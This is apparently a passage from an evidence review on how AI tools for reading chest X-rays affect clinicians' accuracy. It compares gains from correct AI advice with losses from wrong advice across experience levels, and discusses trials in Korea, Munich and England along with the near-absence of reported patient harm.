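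The paper does not report results separately for marked and unmarked films, but it does break them down by pneumothorax size. The software detected 97% of the large pneumothoraces, and the residents' detection rate for those rose from 71% to 89%. It detected only 45% of the small ones, and neither group improved significantly on those. The heat maps may have had little effect on small pneumothoraces, or gains on the marked ones may have cancelled losses on the unmarked ones. The physicians answered before and after seeing the software's output, so the data needed to distinguish these explanations already exist.

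The Turkish pneumothorax study showed physicians only correct AI output, and its measure of benefit is generous. Cırıl and colleagues counted a subtle pneumothorax as caught if the physician had diagnosed it alone or ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI output. By that measure, the rate rose from 54.8% to 85.0%, a gain of 349 answers. But 138 of those answers came from physicians who were unsure and had already said they would order a scan. If planning a scan before seeing the AI output also counts as catching the pneumothorax, the rate rose from 71% to 85%.

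In 30.2% of cases, a physician's two answers about the same patient contradicted each other, partly because the form had no option for "the AI made me order a scan". Without those cases, the overall increase in intended CT scans was 5.1 points instead of 18.6.

Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared a commercial AI system with one emergency physician on 920 patients, with CT as the reference. The two made partly different mistakes. Combining their findings caught more disease but also produced more false alarms. The physician never saw the AI's output, so the study can't show whether a physician would have corrected the AI's mistakes.

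### Whether those who gain most also lose most

Cırıl and colleagues argue that inexperienced physicians stand to gain the most from correct AI and lose the most from wrong AI. They base the claim about wrong AI on a mammography study from Cologne, in which inexperienced readers were the most easily misled.

The argument is plausible, but it needs an extra assumption. Correct advice can help only where the reader would have been wrong, and wrong advice can do harm only where the reader would have been right:

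gain = (1 − unaided accuracy) × share of wrong answers that the advice reverses

loss = unaided accuracy × share of right answers that the advice reverses

In an invented example, a junior reading alone is right 60% of the time and a senior 90%, and each adopts the AI's answer in half of all disagreements. Correct advice raises the junior's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the senior's by 5, while wrong advice lowers the junior's by 30 and the senior's by 45. As with the invented Readers A and B, the weaker reader gains more and loses less. The junior would lose more only by adopting the AI's answer considerably more often than the senior, which is likely if the junior is less able to see that the advice doesn't fit the film.

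The 2025 Michigan experiment measured both sides for physicians and for the clinicians with shorter training.

| Diagnostic accuracy | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right predictions, unaided → with AI | 82% → 87% | 76% → 82% |
| Mostly wrong predictions, unaided → with AI | 64% → 58% | 68% → 45% |
| Share of wrong answers reversed by right predictions | 28% | 25% |
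| Share of right answers reversed by wrong predictions | 9% | 34% |

The last two rows are rough estimates from the formulas above, which assume that the advice never pushed anyone in the opposite direction. The two groups gained about equally, 5 and 6 points, but the nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 23 points while the physicians lost 6. Without AI, they were no worse than the physicians at these diagnoses. The physicians deferred to right predictions three times as often as to wrong ones, while the others deferred to both at similar rates. In Gaube's study, radiologists were also better than the other physicians at accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

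Averaged over all 135 predictions, the physicians gained nearly 3 points from the AI and the other group gained nothing.

Only 35 nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw the wrong scores, and they judged about 130 of them. The 17-point difference between the two groups' losses has a margin of error of about 14 points even if every answer is treated as independent. For treatment decisions the losses were 18 and 10 points, a difference well within that margin. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because they had not recruited enough people to compare subgroups. They suggest that clinicians who normally work under supervision may be more willing to agree with an outside opinion.

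There is more evidence on the gains. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 18 readers in Taiwan, three from each of six groups, judged 125 films without AI and, a month later, with commercial AI software. The groups included radiographers, who take the X-rays. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap to a perfect AUC of 1 each group closed with the AI.

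| Readers | AUC alone | AUC with AI | Share of shortfall closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 27% |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | 26% |
| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 | 24% |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | 39% |
| Postgraduate-year residents | 0.711 | 0.832 | 42% |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 59% |

The weaker readers improved more with AI, even relative to their room for improvement, as would be expected if they deferred to it more often. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the session with AI always came second.

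The Turkish results show the opposite pattern. Under the stricter count, which treats a physician who already wanted a scan as safe from the start, correct AI advice raised the rate on subtle pneumothoraces by 17 points among emergency medicine specialists, 16 among residents and 13 among general practitioners. The specialists gained most even though they started with the highest rate. Experience may have helped them recognise that the AI's box was right, or they may be quicker to order a CT scan.

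The junior radiographers in Ho and colleagues' study relied on the software most, so they would be the most interesting group to test with wrong advice. But the software alone had an AUC of 0.965, so it made few mistakes for them to follow, and the paper does not report separate results for the films the software misread. The junior radiographers did not always accept its reading. For example, a skin fold on one film looked like the edge of a collapsed lung, and some of them still called it a pneumothorax with the AI's help.

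## Clinical trials and routine use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, no patient's treatment depended on the reader's answer. Studies in working hospitals and clinics are closer to real care, but most average together the cases where the AI was right and those where it was wrong, and many measure only speed.

### A randomised trial at a health check

In *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 10,476 people having health checks in South Korea to two groups. One of three radiologists, with 13 to 36 years of experience, read each chest X-ray. In one group, the radiologist also saw the results of a commercial AI nodule detector. The researchers counted a nodule as found only if it was large enough to need follow-up and a CT scan within three months confirmed it.

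| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,238 | 5,238 |
| Positive reports | 122 (2.3%) | 100 (1.9%) |
| Nodules needing follow-up found | 31 (0.59%) | 13 (0.25%) |
| Cancers found | 8 | 0 |
| False referrals, as a share of positive reports | 56 (45.9%) | 56 (56.0%) |

The radiologists found more than twice as many nodules with the software (p = 0.008) and made exactly as many false referrals.

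This result is far from what the Rhode Island experiment would predict, where a false "Abnormal" reversed about 70% of the radiologists' correct answers. If the Korean software falsely marked 5% of films, about the false-alarm rate of the Tokyo pneumothorax software, the radiologists would have seen roughly 260 false marks. Accepting 70% of them would have added about 180 positive reports. The AI group had only 22 more positive reports than the other group, along with 18 more confirmed nodules. Chance could have moved the difference in reports by about 30 either way. Unless the software made very few false marks, the radiologists must have dismissed most of them.

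The trial provides less evidence about missed disease. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*, the radiologist William Auffermann puts the share of films with such nodules at 1.1%. That is about 58 people in each group, so the radiologists found a little over half of the nodules with AI and less than a quarter without it. About 27 people in the AI group had a nodule that the radiologist did not report. The software may have marked some of those nodules and the radiologist may have dismissed the marks. It may have left others unmarked, and the lack of a mark may have reassured a radiologist who would otherwise have looked harder.

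### How an average can hide harm

Like the averages in reading experiments, a trial's overall result can hide worse performance on the films the AI got wrong, because wrong AI results usually affect far fewer patients than correct ones.

Suppose the software in the Korean trial failed to mark 4 of the 13 nodules that radiologists would have found alone, and that this reversed 31% of their correct readings of those 4, as the false "Normal" did in Rhode Island. The AI group would then have lost about one nodule. The trial's results would be the same whether the group gained 19 nodules and lost one or gained 18 and lost none. To detect a loss of that size by itself, a trial would need roughly 700,000 people in each group.

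Comparing the two groups on only the films the software got wrong would be much more sensitive, and this trial may already have the data. According to RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023), the software analysed each film before the system assigned the person to a group. It therefore also produced results for the group without AI, though the radiologists never saw them. On films with a false mark, the difference in positive reports between the groups would measure how much worse radiologists read with the mark than without AI in real care. If 5% of films had a false mark, each group would have about 260 to compare. The comparison for unmarked nodules would be much weaker because there were so few nodules.

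### Faster reading in Munich

Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial AI products in a crossover study, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the films of 1,200 patients once without AI and once with each product, with 14 days between sessions. The patients were consecutive, so the study had a hospital's ordinary mix of films. But it used the hospital's final reports as the reference, so the study readings presumably didn't affect anyone's treatment.

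None of the products consistently improved accuracy. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several radiologist-product pairings were less accurate than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives.

Some of those false positives may have been real findings. The researchers had CT scans for only some patients. For the others, if a product pointed out a real nodule that the hospital's report had missed, reporting it would have counted as a false positive. With five readers, four products and five kinds of finding, there were also 100 comparisons, and some would look worse by chance. Still, the Munich radiologists became more confident without becoming more accurate, which may also have happened to the radiologists in Gaube's 2023 experiment.

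The Korean radiologists, who had far more experience, did not make more false referrals with AI. Their experience might explain the difference, but they were also looking for one kind of finding and using different software.

### Queues, drafts and agreement rates

Some hospitals use the software to decide which film a radiologist reads first. If it wrongly marks a film as normal, the patient waits longer because the film stays in the queue. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested prioritisation in the LungIMPACT trial. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays from five English hospital trusts, according to UHB's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. Radiologists reported sooner with prioritisation, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, according to ReachMD's *AI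 Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026). Time to diagnosis and cancer stage did not differ either.

These averages could hide longer waits for patients whose cancer the software missed. The AI and the radiologists' reports often disagreed, but disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing* quotes Woznitza as expecting rich data on false negatives and false positives. Separate waiting times for the false negatives would show whether those patients waited longer.

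In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a study of 296 patients, junior radiologists edited AI-drafted reports. They read 18.3% faster than colleagues working without drafts, and experts scored their reports higher on average (4.37 compared with 4.11). According to the preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), a senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital issued it. An error that a junior accepted from a draft would therefore have reached the patient only if the senior radiologist also missed it.

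Huang and colleagues' model drafted reports in a 12-hospital health system. Other radiologists reviewed a random sample of reports without knowing which had started from an AI draft. This kept the reviewers' opinions of AI from influencing their ratings, but a random sample contains few drafts with a serious error.

Rates of agreement between radiologists and AI software are hard to interpret. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* measured agreement using the reports of 3,113 people at Korean health-screening centres. It counted a radiologist as agreeing with the software even when the radiologist had added a lesion that the software missed. The radiologists also wrote their reports after seeing the software's results, so agreement could mean that the software was right or that they had followed its mistake.

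Other studies deliberately do not measure accuracy. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* followed eight radiologists using commercial software in routine work, and its stated focus was reporting efficiency.

### Almost no published reports of harm

No published case report, hospital audit or incident report seems to describe a patient whose treatment went wrong because a physician accepted a mistaken AI reading of a chest X-ray. The case report *When the Diaphragm Deceives* describes a success in an emergency department with no radiologist on site, where the software flagged fluid trapped beneath a lung and an ultrasound scan confirmed it. In Lee's Seoul study, a radiologist first marked and then dismissed a 65-year-old man's cancer, which shows how the harm could happen, but that was a reading experiment.

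The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. A missed nodule is often discovered months later, when someone reviews the earlier X-ray, and it will look like an ordinary miss unless the hospital stored what the software displayed. The radiologist may not remember the AI result, or may never have known that it influenced the reading. Physicians also have more reason to write up a clever catch than their own mistake. Regulators' databases of device incidents may contain cases that never reached a journal.

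### How the experiments differ from practice

The differences do not all push the measured drop in the same direction.

| In the experiments | In practice | The measured drop is probably |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the advice is wrong | Few results are wrong, but many marks are | Too large for false alarms, too small for missed disease |
| Half the films show cancer | In screening, about 1% show a nodule that needs follow-up, and only some of those are cancer | Too large, especially for false alarms |
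| No consequences for patients | A mistake can harm someone | Slightly too large |
| A web page | A diagnostic workstation | Too large |
| No earlier films or colleagues | Often both | Too large |
| Readers are new to the tool | Readers have used it for months or years | Too small |

In a hypothetical screening of 1,000 people, 11 have a nodule that needs follow-up. The software marks 10 of them and falsely marks about 49 (5%) of the others. About 5% of all its results are wrong, but more than 80% of its marks are false, compared with one of its roughly 940 "normal" results. A radiologist who used the software for a year would learn to doubt its marks and trust its "normal" results. Radiologists would not learn either habit in an experiment with eight films, two of them with wrong advice.

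AI marks are less often wrong in a hospital, where more patients are ill, but they are still unreliable. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI* describes a test of commercial tools on about 2,000 films, a third of which showed at least one of three common findings. The tools' positive results were correct 40% to 50% of the time for airspace disease and 56% to 86% of the time for pneumothorax. The radiologists' positive results for pneumothorax were correct 96% of the time.

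The 2025 review by Zhao, Packer and colleagues, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, covers 34 studies in which radiologists read scans with and without AI. On average, 49% of the cases had cancer. A reader who expects disease on half the scans has more reason to believe the AI when it wrongly marks a scan "Abnormal" than one who rarely expects it.

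Rare disease also limits how much a false "normal" can lower detection. Without AI, the Rhode Island radiologists caught 88% of the cancers on most of their films, while the Korean radiologists found only 23% of the nodules. The Korean radiologists therefore could not have lost 30 percentage points, as the Rhode Island radiologists did. The AI could still reverse a larger share of their correct readings, because a reader who expects a normal film has little reason to question a "normal" result.

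Physicians probably take more care with patients than with a survey that pays in gift cards. The effect may be small, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference in Agarwal's experiment. But fear of lawsuits could make radiologists reluctant to overrule the AI even when it is wrong.

A workstation makes it easier to check a suspicious shadow, which should help physicians reject wrong advice. But physicians in hospitals also face interruptions and long lists of films, and in Matsumoto's study the fastest reader followed the AI most. Vignette studies that let physicians take their time may underestimate the harm wrong advice does when they are rushed.

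Earlier films can help radiologists catch AI errors. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* shows a film from a 71-year-old man whose scarring in both lungs was misread as airspace disease by all four AI tools. Scars last for years, so a radiologist who can open last year's film can often see that nothing has changed. A physician looking at one film on a web page has to judge from that film alone. Colleagues can also catch errors, but not everywhere, as the backlog of unreviewed films at the Portsmouth trust showed.

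The best evidence on how radiologists' responses to AI change with experience comes from CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool reported at first, and 12% by the second year.

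The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period, which would give them less time to check. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to reveal a modest number of wrong diagnoses.

Over the whole period, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. When they diagnosed a clot that the tool had not reported, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but clots can also clear with treatment, so the follow-up scans can't show whether the radiologists or the tool were right.
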